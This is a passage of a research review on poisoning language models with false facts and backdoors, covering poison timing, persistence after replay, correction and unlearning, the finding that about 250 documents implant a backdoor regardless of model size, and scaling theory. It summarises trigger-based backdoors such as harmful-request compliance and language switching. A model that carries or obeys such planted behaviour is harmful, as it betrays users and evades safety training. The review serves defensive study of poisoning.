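cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ)(1 − ηᵢ₊₂λ) … (1 − η_Tλ),

where T is the last step. Early steps lose weight because many later steps shrink their contribution. The last steps also count for little if the learning rate ηᵢ is close to zero by then. The formula still overstates the influence of early text, because an early adjustment may no longer fit once the rest of the network has changed, so Bergsma and colleagues added a correction for how far training had progressed.

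They tested the idea by training a 610-million-parameter model on 50 billion tokens. A tenth of the tokens were a code-rich mixture, placed in a different tenth of the run each time. The model performed best on code when the mixture was placed where the re-evaluation loss was lowest. When they cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the run, that position was before the cut. They also continued pre-training a larger model, with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero. Useful text worked better in the middle of this update than at the end, at all three peak rates they tried.

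Studies of carefully selected text point the same way, although they differ on whether to put it last:

- *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training* (2026) reports that high-scoring text helped at the end of pre-training, while the same kind of text only at the start made hardly any difference.
- *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a gain from adding more curated text to the last 10% of a run if the learning rate had stayed high until then. With a cosine schedule, under which the rate was already low, the score fell slightly.
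- *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) also found that, with a cosine schedule, text for the target task did worse at the end than spread throughout the run.
- *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) derives a similar rule in a simplified mathematical model, where putting the special text last is best at a constant rate but may not be if the rate falls steeply.

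These studies were not designed to test false text, but the same pattern probably holds for poison, since the training procedure treats true and false sentences alike. When an update raises the learning rate again, its text has more influence than text at the end of the first run had. An update at a very low rate, such as those of Parmar and colleagues, gives each sentence less influence, and false text near its end may have almost no effect.

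*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) also describes a primacy bias, in which what a network learns early can make it worse at fitting later text. The effect was strongest in models with little spare capacity, so a small network might learn less from an update than the two-answer model predicts, whether the text is true or false.

### The same poison at different points in training

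No published experiment seems to have tested the same false fact early in a first run, late in that run and in a later update, with a matched control for each. The closest is a backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues, who took checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through its first run. They then trained each one on up to ten batches made entirely of poison, which taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger.

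With the same low learning rate, the backdoor worked well at all three checkpoints after about four batches. With the original rates, which were higher at the earlier checkpoints, it took roughly as many batches, though the results at the earliest checkpoint were noisier. The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no visible difference. This is expected for a trigger that no earlier text contradicted, but it does not show what happens to a fact that the model has seen thousands of times. Four batches also amount to about 4,000 poisoned samples in a row, which no outsider could arrange.

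The same group varied the order of the data more directly when they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Poison spread evenly through the data worked best. At a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned samples at the end worked about as well, but samples at the start lost most of their effect during the clean training that followed. When the learning rate fell steadily towards zero, poison at the end was much less effective. In one comparison with only 20 samples, poison at the start worked better than poison at the end, and Souly and colleagues could not explain why.

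A direct test with facts need not require a separate first run for every condition. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a single pre-training run that combined many experiments, including two of the backdoors of Zhang and colleagues. Researchers could use the same design to insert some false facts early in the run, others late, and others only in an update. They would also have to count the true statements about each fact at every stage, because the effect of having few true statements around a late falsehood would otherwise look like an effect of timing alone.

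## Whether the effect lasts after the poisoning stops

Researchers use the word "persistence" for four different tests:

- whether a false answer stays from one checkpoint to the next while the poisoned training continues
- whether it survives replay (further training on unrelated text)
- whether it survives correction (further training on the true facts)
- whether it survives post-training

A falsehood can survive some of these tests but not others. After a real update, something like replay happens by default, because most of the text in the next update is unrelated to any particular claim. Correction requires true statements about the claim, which appear in the training data only if someone has noticed the error or people keep writing about the subject.

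### While the poisoned training continues

Churina and colleagues measured false answers while the models were still training on poisoned data. The models read false texts until the last step, so a false answer that persists for thousands of steps shows only that continued exposure maintains it.

Churina and colleagues planned to measure whether clean data could reverse the damage, but their 2025 workshop abstract gives no result. The reversals in the revised paper come from activation patching, which does not change the model's weights and so cannot show whether training on clean text would undo the damage.

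### A game that depends on the poisoned fact

Tian and Rizoiu did test replay and correction. They also built a card game, Guess the Capital, to see whether a false fact affects decisions that depend on it.

The two smallest models were trained on short sentences about 43 countries, including 465 true statements of each country's capital. Eleven of the countries got up to 1,000 extra sentences each, which named a false capital in the poisoned run and the true one in the matched control. At 1,000 extra sentences, 68% of the poisoned run's statements naming a capital for each of these countries were false, and the poison rate was about 35%, far more than an outsider could achieve in a real update.

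In the game, a board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A program asks the model seven questions, such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?", and then picks a card by a fixed rule. The training text doesn't mention the game, so the picks for two models can differ only if the models answer the questions differently.

Each card has its own pattern of seven correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. The program picks the card whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Three of the eight patterns on a board might look like this:

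| If the capital were | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Berlin | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rome | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |

The answers for Paris and Berlin differ only on questions 2 to 5. If a poisoned model gives the Berlin answer only to question 2, Paris is still the closest card. If it gives the Berlin answers to questions 2 and 3 and the Paris answers to the rest, the Paris, Berlin and Rome cards each differ from its answers on two questions. The program breaks the tie using the model's probabilities, so a model that answers inconsistently can end up with a city that nobody planted.

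The table shows results for 1,000 false statements per country, averaged over five training runs per model. For "direct questions", the researchers gave each model sentence openings such as "The capital of France is" and compared the probabilities of the two capitals.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct questions | False card picked in the game, control → poisoned | True card picked in the game, control → poisoned |
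|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 100% | 6.9 → 21.3% | 56.5 → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 100% | 1.6 → 5.6% | 88.7 → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 97.2% | 1.8 → 4.9% | 91.4 → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 96.4% | 2.4 → 6.8% | 84.7 → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 99.4% | 1.1 → 2.8% | 95.8 → 88.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 98.6% | 3.1 → 13.4% | 88.1 → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 99.6% | 0.3 → 2.7% | 99.4 → 96.1% |
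| Kimi-Linear, 48 billion | 95.8% | 2.6 → 6.4% | 84.2 → 78.9% |

The models chose the false capital on nearly every direct question, but false picks in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. In seven of the eight models, accuracy fell by more than false picks rose. In the smallest model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions that separate the true capital from the false one, but rose slightly on questions that group the two together. The other errors arose because this mix of answers often led to a third card.

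Poisoning could also have an effect when a model still answered the direct question correctly. With 500 false statements per country, a false share of 52%, the two smallest models still scored the true answer higher in 15 of 33 cases (eleven countries in three runs), roughly as the two-answer model of the previous section predicts. In the smallest model, those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which the pick changed from the true capital to the false one. The true answer's lead in those cases had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 in log-probability per token.

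The training text repeated five sentence templates, which may partly explain the gap between results on the direct questions and in the game. O'Neill and colleagues found that models taught through repeated statements could often recite a fact but not apply it. More varied false text might therefore affect more decisions than the text in this experiment did.

The falsehood also affected more answers when the model had to state it first. When asked only for the currency of Chile's capital, a poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model gave the Chilean peso. When it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Across 231 questions of this kind, the poisoned models of that size gave the answer for the false city 63 times when they named the capital first, but only once when they gave the answer alone. The truthful controls never did so. Only four of the questions met the researchers'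 strictest conditions, including a correct answer from the control in both formats, so the example shows that this can happen but not how often.

### After replay

False answers became more common after replay. For the replay, Tian and Rizoiu trained the poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for another 2,048 steps, about 2 million tokens, on geography statements that left out the poisoned countries. The number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165, with an increase in each of the three runs.

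Text about other countries does not teach the model the true capital. If the model forgets the false capital, it could just as well become less certain of the answer as return to the true one. The true capital's probability may have risen for a simpler reason, which is that more training on short geography sentences could make the model more likely to begin its answer with any city name.

The replay text had only 120 different statements, so training must have repeated each one hundreds of times. A smaller test, with one run each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, also used background text that was new to the models. One model still named the false capital in 11 of 12 sentences, and the other did so in all 12.

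This seems to conflict with Chang and colleagues' finding that a model's memory of new passages fades during ordinary training. But their models were trained on each invented passage at most ten times, whereas the models here were trained on thousands of false sentences about each capital. A real update would also contain far more than 2 million tokens of unrelated text, so the false answers might fade over a longer period. Backdoors can weaken under further clean training, as the next section describes.

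### After correction

Tian and Rizoiu tested correction on the same Qwen model in two versions of the experiment, with three runs each. In one, they added 1,000 false statements per country to the 465 true ones. In the other, they replaced every true statement about the eleven countries with a false one by rotating the capitals among those countries. They then trained all the models on true statements for 2,048 steps.

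| | False statements added | True statements replaced |
|---|---|---|
| True capital preferred after correction | 98.8% | 96.4–100% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 88.8% | 81.1–93.5% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 82.7% | 10.8% |

Correction restored the direct answers in both versions. But in the replacement version, the corrected models scored below the 12.5% expected from random picks in the game. Truthful controls that received the same correction reached 88.4%.

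These models still played well before the correction, so the loss occurred during it. Tian and Rizoiu describe this as correction that restores the fact but not the decisions built on it, which wrongly suggests that the poison had already ruined the decisions.

The false capitals do not explain the loss, since only 25 of the 825 picks were the false card. On 696 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five direct questions but still made the wrong pick. The models answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions where that was correct and 49.0% of those where it was wrong, which is close to guessing. Even on questions that grouped the true and false capitals together, they were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the controls. They seem to have lost the ability to answer such questions about these countries. Learning one complete set of capitals and then another may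 have left contradictory traces, but the experiment does not test this.

To separate the effect of the true statements from that of further training, Tian and Rizoiu also gave both kinds of model the same amount of replay and computed, for game accuracy G,

(G of the poisoned model after correction − after replay) − (G of the control after correction − after replay).

The three runs gave −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points, so correction lowered the poisoned models' accuracy far more than the controls'. In the run with −27.3, the other figures imply that replay alone had already lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by about 20 points or more. At least one poisoned model therefore lost accuracy easily under any further training.

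This result comes from three runs of one model. The researchers had planned to pair each of three models with each of three kinds of fact (capitals, atomic numbers and postal abbreviations). In six of the nine combinations, even the truthfully trained controls played too badly to continue, and in two others the controls deteriorated later. The controls stayed good throughout only for the Qwen model with capitals.

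The version with added statements is closer to a real update, where true and false claims usually appear together. Tian and Rizoiu write that correction restored most of the decisions, but accuracy had fallen only slightly, from 88.8% to 82.7%, so there was little to recover. Some controls also did badly, and poisoned models did better than truthful ones in some cases and worse in others.

Some effect of the poison remained. After correction, the true capital's median lead in log-probability was about 5 in the poisoned models and 13 to 17 in the controls. When instructed to use the false capital, the poisoned models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the controls on 72. By the reasoning of the previous section, a smaller lead means a later update would need less false text to flip the answer again, but the researchers did not test this.

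Corrected answers can last. After correction, the Llama and Gemma models from the smaller replay test named the true capital in all 12 sentences. They were then trained on another 512,000 tokens that did not mention the facts, and neither gave a false capital in 48 further questions.

### A rumour about the Australian bushfires

Tian and Rizoiu also used a real rumour. In January 2020, posts on Facebook claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. The police had reported legal action against 183 people for all kinds of fire offences, including 24 charged over allegedly lighting fires on purpose.

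The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 passages from the posts, on accurate versions of the same passages, or on neutral text. (The appendix lists the model as Qwen2.5, but the main text lists it as Qwen3.5.) They then asked it for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, mostly without mentioning arson.

After the model was trained on the false posts, 15 of its 36 answers claimed there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the accurate versions and 1 after neutral text. The three runs produced 5, 2 and 8 of these false answers, out of 12 answers each. Seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

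A second experiment varied the number and the wording separately, with 12 answers for each combination:

| Passages used in training | Answers claiming arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people, charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The models learned the false story from the word "arrests", even when the number was correct.

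Models trained on the false posts repeated the exact false number less often as training continued, but this did not correct their answers. When asked how many people faced charges for deliberately lit fires, they gave 183 in 22 of 48 answers a quarter of the way through training, but in only 3 at the end. Tian and Rizoiu then checked whether each reported number exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure, 24, exceeds neither, yet wrong results rose from 78 to 86 of 96 over the same period. Of the 22 early answers of 183, 15 had changed by the end to 133, which also exceeds both limits.

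The paper concludes that the models forgot the number but kept the idea that it was large. The neutral models' results weaken this interpretation. These models were never trained on the posts, but they also often answered 133, and their wrong results rose from 55 to 68 of 96. The final difference of 18 wrong results between the two groups is better evidence of a lasting effect than the rise in wrong results.

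### Forgetting with and without poison

Some of the lasting damage after a poisoned update also occurs when the training text is true. In a separate experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on text that gave the capital of Spain as either Madrid (the control) or Beijing (the poisoned version), and tested it on the MMLU benchmark. The original model scored 77.35%, the control 73.28% and the poisoned model 72.97%. The poisoned model was 4.39 points below the original but 0.31 points below the control, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When they taught the model the false claim that the spleen is on the right side of the body, it scored 8.0 points below the original and 0.2 below the control.

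Comparing a poisoned model with the original model can also hide an effect. When each question came with five worked examples, the original and the poisoned Spain model both scored about 72.1%, about one point below the control's 73.2%. But a single control is not always reliable. In another run of the Spain experiment, the control fell to 61.1%, which made the poisoned model look more than ten points better.

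### Challenging the model in conversation

A user who suspects an error may argue with the model, but this doesn't change its weights. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how well implanted claims withstand such arguments. For each claim, they generated 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that treated it as true. They then trained a finished 70-billion-parameter Llama assistant on a mix of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, using next-token prediction and a LoRA adapter.

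The 24 claims differed in plausibility. Some were about events after the model's original training data ended, for example that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group. Others misstated earlier news or made subtle technical errors, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

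The group challenged the model in three ways:

1. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles.
2. They gave it a text that contained the claim and asked what was wrong with it.
3. They had another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, argue against the claim over four turns.

Most claims withstood all three, and the model sometimes supported them with details from its training documents. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge held up less well. The model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text about it. In a related test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, up to about 1,200 tokens of additional reasoning made almost no difference.

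Slocum and colleagues also found that all but the most implausible implanted claims affected practical tasks. A model taught that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F used the false temperature when writing code for an oven. The effects in the capital game were small, probably for two reasons. The game used five repeated templates, while Slocum and colleagues used far more varied documents and found that this variety was a main cause of the wider effect. A false capital of France is also closer to the claims that contradicted basic knowledge, which were the most fragile.

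The results for recent events should be treated with some caution. The group chose surprising true events, so the model often favored the false versions even before training. The dose was also extreme, with tens of thousands of documents about one claim and none that contradicted it. The bushfire models of Tian and Rizoiu, which received a much lower dose, were easier to correct. When the prompt explained the difference between charges and other legal action, none of 12 answers claimed arson arrests.

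### Removing the poison by unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain examples. The sure way to do this is to retrain without those examples. Methods that need less compute approximate this by adjusting the existing weights.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method the complete set of poisoned examples, which a developer would rarely have. No method removed the effects of all the attacks. They conclude that these methods currently offer limited benefit over retraining. In the attack on language models, a trigger word such as "Disney" made the model misjudge the sentiment of a text, so the result is better evidence about backdoors than about false facts.

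*Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "unlearning", cites this work to argue that a model can stop reproducing a text and still show its influence. It does not test the claim independently.

Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, report better results for models that summarise documents. Their poisoned examples paired ordinary documents with hostile, biased or factually wrong summaries, and needed no trigger. The defence has three steps:

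1. Estimate how strongly each training example i affects the model's loss on trusted examples t, using the influence function −∇Lₜᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ. Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on an example, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss.
2. Check the most influential examples for signs of poisoning, such as a summary that contradicts its document.
3. Train on the suspicious examples in reverse, by gradient ascent, which raises their loss.

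This recovered 85.3% of the original behaviour on average, and 78–82% when the attacker had designed the poison to escape detection. The summaries scored almost as well as before on the usual quality measure. But the datasets were small, and poison made up 2.5–50% of the examples. Finding a few false sentences in an update of 100 billion tokens would be much harder, and when many websites repeat a false claim, no single document may have an unusual influence.

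Another weakness of gradient ascent for restoring a fact is that it lowers the probability of the false answer without controlling which answer replaces it. In the two-answer model of the previous section, that probability can only go to the true answer. In a real model, it could go to many other wrong answers, so a developer would probably have to combine unlearning with correction.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest further limits to unlearning. *MUBox* (2025) reports that its success varied considerably with the type of attack. One test used mislabelled images, which resemble false statements more than backdoors do. In that test, an unlearning method failed to preserve the model's accuracy when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that even retraining from scratch fails if some poison remains unidentified in the data.

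If the developer can identify the poisoned text in an update, they can go back to the checkpoint from before the update and repeat only that round without it. If the poison was in the first training run, they would have to repeat the whole run.

### After post-training

Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks on a first training run, and three survived SFT and DPO. The evidence that poisoning lasts is weaker for updates. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu alternated poisoned training with instruction examples, and the models still scored about 2 points lower on MMLU than models trained on instructions alone. But the experiment had no control trained on truthful text, and the instruction examples did not come after the poisoned training, as they would in normal post-training. Whether a falsehood from an update survives post-training therefore remains open.

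The table collects the main results. The entries use different measures, so their percentages are not comparable.

| Study | Stage poisoned | What followed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Churina and colleagues | Update | More poisoned training | False answers, while exposure continued |
| Tian and Rizoiu, falsehoods added | Update | Replay | False answers, which rose from 121 to 146 of 165 |
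| Tian and Rizoiu, falsehoods added | Update | Correction | A smaller lead for the truth; game accuracy of 82.7% |
| Tian and Rizoiu, truths replaced | Update | Correction | Almost no false answers, but game accuracy fell to 10.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues | First run | SFT and DPO | Gibberish, prompt-stealing and false-comparison attacks; the jailbreak never worked |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Supervised fine-tuning | Safety training | Most backdoor behaviour |
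| Slocum and colleagues | Further training of a finished assistant | Challenges in the prompt, no training | Most claims, except those against basic knowledge |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Training of image classifiers and fine-tuning of language models | Eight unlearning methods | The effects of at least one attack under every method |
| Thota and Nilizadeh | Fine-tuning for summarisation | Unlearning by gradient ascent | About 15% of the change in behaviour, on average |

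## How the effect depends on model size

Developers usually train larger models on more text, so whether a larger model counts as more vulnerable to poison depends on what an experiment holds fixed as the corpus grows. Under the Chinchilla rule, a common guideline, a model gets about 20 training tokens per parameter. The table applies this rule to two models, with invented doses and poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each.

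| Held fixed | 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 10 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Poison rate | 0.001%, or 200 documents | 0.001%, or 2,000 documents |
| Number of poisoned documents | 200, a rate of 0.001% | 200, a rate of 0.0001% |
| False share for one fact | 50%, or 500 true and 500 false statements | 50%, or 5,000 true and 5,000 false statements |

If a larger model trained on ten times as much text does worse at the same poison rate, the reason may simply be that it read ten times as much poison. If it does worse with the same number of poisoned documents, the additional clean text did not protect it. If it does worse at the same false share, it moved further towards the falsehood on the same balance of true and false evidence. Some researchers fix all three quantities by training every size on the same corpus. Zhang and colleagues did this with 100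 billion tokens, but in practice a developer would train the larger model on more text.

### 250 poisoned documents at every size

Souly and colleagues tested whether an attacker must poison a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of documents. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data and used three random seeds per combination, making 72 models in all.

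The backdoor was Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the group had it continue 300 held-out text openings with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average by more than 50.

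With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed. Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them total 420,000 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million, half the usual text | 6 billion | 0.007% |
| 600 million, usual amount | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
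| 13 billion, usual amount | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest corpus was 43 times the size of the smallest, yet the same number of poisoned documents was enough to create a backdoor with either. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at each model size, a pattern that was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

The evidence that clean text offers little protection is strongest for the two smaller models, because the researchers changed the amount of text without changing the model only for those two. At 7 and 13 billion parameters, the larger model was also trained on more text. Souly and colleagues consider it possible that a larger model learns a backdoor from fewer examples while the extra clean text slightly weakens the attack, so that the two effects cancel out.

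Researchers have concluded that attacks become easier as models grow, because a larger corpus offers more places to plant text while the number of documents needed stays nearly constant. Their experiments support the claim that this number stays nearly constant. The claim that attackers have more places to plant text depends on how developers collect data, and it would not hold for a developer who enlarges the corpus with text that outsiders cannot edit.

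Fine-tuning gave a similar result for the amount of clean data, though not for model size. The group fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and GPT-3.5-Turbo on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. For a backdoor that made GPT-3.5-Turbo answer in German, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size. They fitted these results with the formula

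success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. For a success rate of 80%, this gives a β of about 32 at 1,000 examples and 37 at 100,000. Both numbers are lower than the 50 to 90 that the runs needed, so the formula is a poor guide to the dose. It does illustrate how little a hundredfold increase in clean data changed the result.

### Resumed checkpoints and clean training

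The Pythia experiments of Souly and colleagues more closely resemble a continual pre-training update. The group started from a partly trained model and used poisoned data to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger, although they kept the original dataset and training settings. The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on made no visible difference.

The researchers also resumed training from the halfway point with poison rates between 0.1% and 5%, mixing poisoned and clean text in various ways. Again, the number of poisoned sequences mattered much more than the rate. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned text, and each batch produces only one update no matter how much poison it contains. An outsider's documents would normally be scattered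 across batches, so this would rarely hinder a real attack.

The researchers then continued training on clean text, as an unpoisoned later update would. In one experiment, they trained a nearly finished Pythia model on five fully poisoned batches, followed by 995 clean steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. The attack's success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the backdoor did not disappear. Immediately after the poisoning, some strings that merely resembled the trigger also activated the backdoor. Clean training soon stopped this, which makes the backdoor harder to notice.

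Chang and colleagues also found a logarithmic decline for invented facts. If the backdoor's success rate kept declining this way, it would fall nearly as much between steps 1,000 and 48,000 as between steps 10 and 1,000. At this batch size, 48,000 steps cover about 100 billion tokens, the smallest update in Parmar and colleagues' recipe. But the experiment ran at the lowest learning rate of the original schedule, and an update that raises the learning rate again might erase the backdoor faster.

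In three longer runs, backdoors that had worked almost perfectly at the start weakened by different amounts over at least 1,700 steps of clean training, depending on how the group had mixed the poison into the earlier text. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so a single measurement soon after poisoning is not enough to tell how long a backdoor will last.

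Other clean training removed the backdoors more thoroughly. When the group fine-tuned the Llama model on poisoned data and then on up to 100,000 clean examples, the attack's success rate fell to nearly zero. They also imitated safety training by teaching models to answer German questions in English. This brought the rate close to zero for Pythia, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5-Turbo. Training on these examples directly counters the planted behaviour, so it is closer to correction than to replay.

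None of these tests compares how long a backdoor lasts in models of different sizes. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors from fine-tuning survived safety training more often in larger models. A larger model could therefore need the same number of poisoned documents as a smaller one to learn a backdoor, but more clean training to lose it.

### How far the figure of 250 carries over

The figure of 250 comes from one simple attack, which makes the model produce gibberish. This requires no knowledge or planning, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more examples. They also did not post-train the models from their main experiment. Other backdoors may still share the finding that the number of examples needed hardly depends on the size of the corpus.

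Even that has only been shown up to 260 billion tokens. The NVIDIA model of Parmar and colleagues has 15 billion parameters, only slightly more than the biggest model here, but it was trained on 8 trillion tokens. In that corpus, 250 such documents would be about 0.000005% of the text, a thirtieth of the lowest rate at which the attack succeeded. There would be one every 32 billion tokens on average, compared with one every billion in the 13-billion-parameter run. If poisoned documents are too far apart, a model might forget each one before it reads the next, as Chang and colleagues suggest for facts. The runs so far show no sign of such a limit but do not rule it out.

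The experiment also used only three doses. If the number of poisoned documents required rose from 110 at one model size to 240 at another, attacks would still fail at 100 and succeed at 250. The similar learning curves make so large a change unlikely, but they do not exclude a smaller one.

The number of poisoned documents needed to make a model learn a false claim about a well-known fact could still grow with the corpus, because the corpus also contains true statements that contradict the claim.

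### A theory of general damage

Halder and colleagues studied general damage rather than backdoors. In their language models, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ, roughly followed the power law Cεᵃ mentioned earlier, where ε is the poison rate. The exponent a was usually not a whole number, which a simple account of training does not predict.

To see why, imagine a model with one adjustable weight x and a clean loss of ½hx², which is lowest at x = 0. If poison pulls on the weight with strength g, the new optimum lies at a distance of about εg/h. The clean loss there is

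½h(εg/h)² = ε²g² / (2h),

so doubling the poison rate quadruples the damage. The group proves that the exponent is generally 2 whenever the loss is smooth enough and training reaches an ordinary minimum. A fractional exponent requires something else.

In Halder and colleagues' solvable model, a learner estimates P unknown numbers from D examples, each of which concerns one of these numbers. The influence U of a clean example has a heavy tail, with a probability t^(−q) of exceeding t, so a few rare examples are far more informative than the rest. The learner caps the influence of any single example at a level τ. A higher cap preserves more information from the rare clean examples, but it also increases the error that each poisoned example can cause. Halder and colleagues calculate the best cap for each poison rate, which depends on the number of examples per unknown number.

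| | Few examples per unknown number | Plenty of examples per unknown number |
|---|---|---|
| Order of limits | P/D stays fixed while ε goes to zero | P/D goes to zero first, then ε |
| Damage for a cap τ | Kτ^(−q) + Cετ² | proportional to (Aτ^(−(q−1)) + Bετ)² |
| Best cap | proportional to ε^(−1/(q+2)) | proportional to ε^(−1/q) |
| Damage at the best cap | proportional to ε^(q/(q+2)) | proportional to ε^(2−2/q) |
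| Exponent for q = 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

With few examples, most of the unknown numbers receive no poison, but any that do have too little clean data to outweigh it. With many examples, every number receives a little poison and a great deal of clean data. For q = 2, cutting the poison rate to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth when examples are few and to a hundredth when they are plentiful. The case with few examples resembles a poorly covered topic in a large corpus, where there may be no true pages to counter a false one. This is only an analogy, because the model contains no sentences or facts.

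Simulations of the solvable model matched both exponents, which supports the mathematics but says nothing about language models. To make that connection, the group argues that limited training time acts like the cap. A network learns some directions in the space of its weights quickly and others very slowly, so a run of finite length leaves the slow ones partly untrained. If β describes how fast the remaining clean error shrinks with training and γ how fast the influence of poison builds up, the exponent becomes

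a = 2β / (β + γ).

This derivation assumes that a quadratic approximation describes late training, that the slow directions follow a power law, that β is larger than γ, and that the run ends near the point where the two effects balance. The researchers found evidence of the power law in one model with 168 million parameters and present the rest as hypotheses.

The language-model experiments used five models, ranging from 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters, trained on web text with added imitation chats. In each chat, the user's message contained a trigger and the reply was either random characters or a French translation of an English text. The poison rates were higher than in backdoor studies because the aim was to measure general damage.

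For gibberish and for French, both the exponent a and the constant C changed with model size and during training. At the planned end of training with gibberish, both were higher in larger models. A higher exponent makes the damage shrink faster as the poison rate falls, so larger models are not necessarily more sensitive at every poison rate. In an invented example, if Δ is ε^0.8 for a small model and 2ε for a large one, the large model is damaged more at a poison rate of 10% (0.20 against 0.16) but half as much at 0.1% (0.002 against 0.004). The damage is equal at about 3%.

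Training length also complicates the comparison. The planned budgets were 8.7 billion tokens for the smallest model and 39.9 billion for the largest, but the group's formula gives only about 20 billion for the largest. If the largest model did train on 39.9 billion, its result mixes the effect of size with that of longer training. The clean and poisoned models also had the same total number of tokens, so the poisoned ones trained on less clean text. Part of the damage may come from this reduction, and a control with the same amount of clean text would measure it.

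The theory predicts that the exponent falls during training in smaller models and rises in larger ones. Halder and colleagues developed the theory to explain these same runs, so agreement with those runs is weaker evidence than a successful prediction for new models would be. They warn that the power law may not hold at very small poison rates, where real attacks are most likely. Their experiments used poison similar to that of Souly and colleagues, but they are not a replication, because a backdoor can work perfectly without affecting perplexity on clean text.

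### Earlier results from fine-tuning

The idea that larger models are easier to poison came from research on fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters on ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive or a comment is toxic. Their trigger was the name "James Bond". In the strongest version of the attack, they gave positive labels to negative texts that mentioned the name. They then inserted the name into negative texts from 13 tasks the models had not been trained on, and counted how often the models judged these texts positive.

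Models of all sizes trained on the same roughly 5,000 examples. When 100 of these (about 2%) were poisoned, the 3-billion-parameter model made this error more than twice as often as the 770-million-parameter model. With more poisoned examples, the 3- and 11-billion-parameter models both reached error rates of nearly 100%, so a difference between sizes can disappear once there are enough of them to affect every model.

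Wan and colleagues also found that the attack became stronger when they trained for more rounds. Larger models often fit the same data in fewer rounds, so at a fixed ten rounds they may have learned all of it, including the poison, more thoroughly. Results also varied between runs of the same size. Using a smaller model or training it less limited the attack but also lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks.

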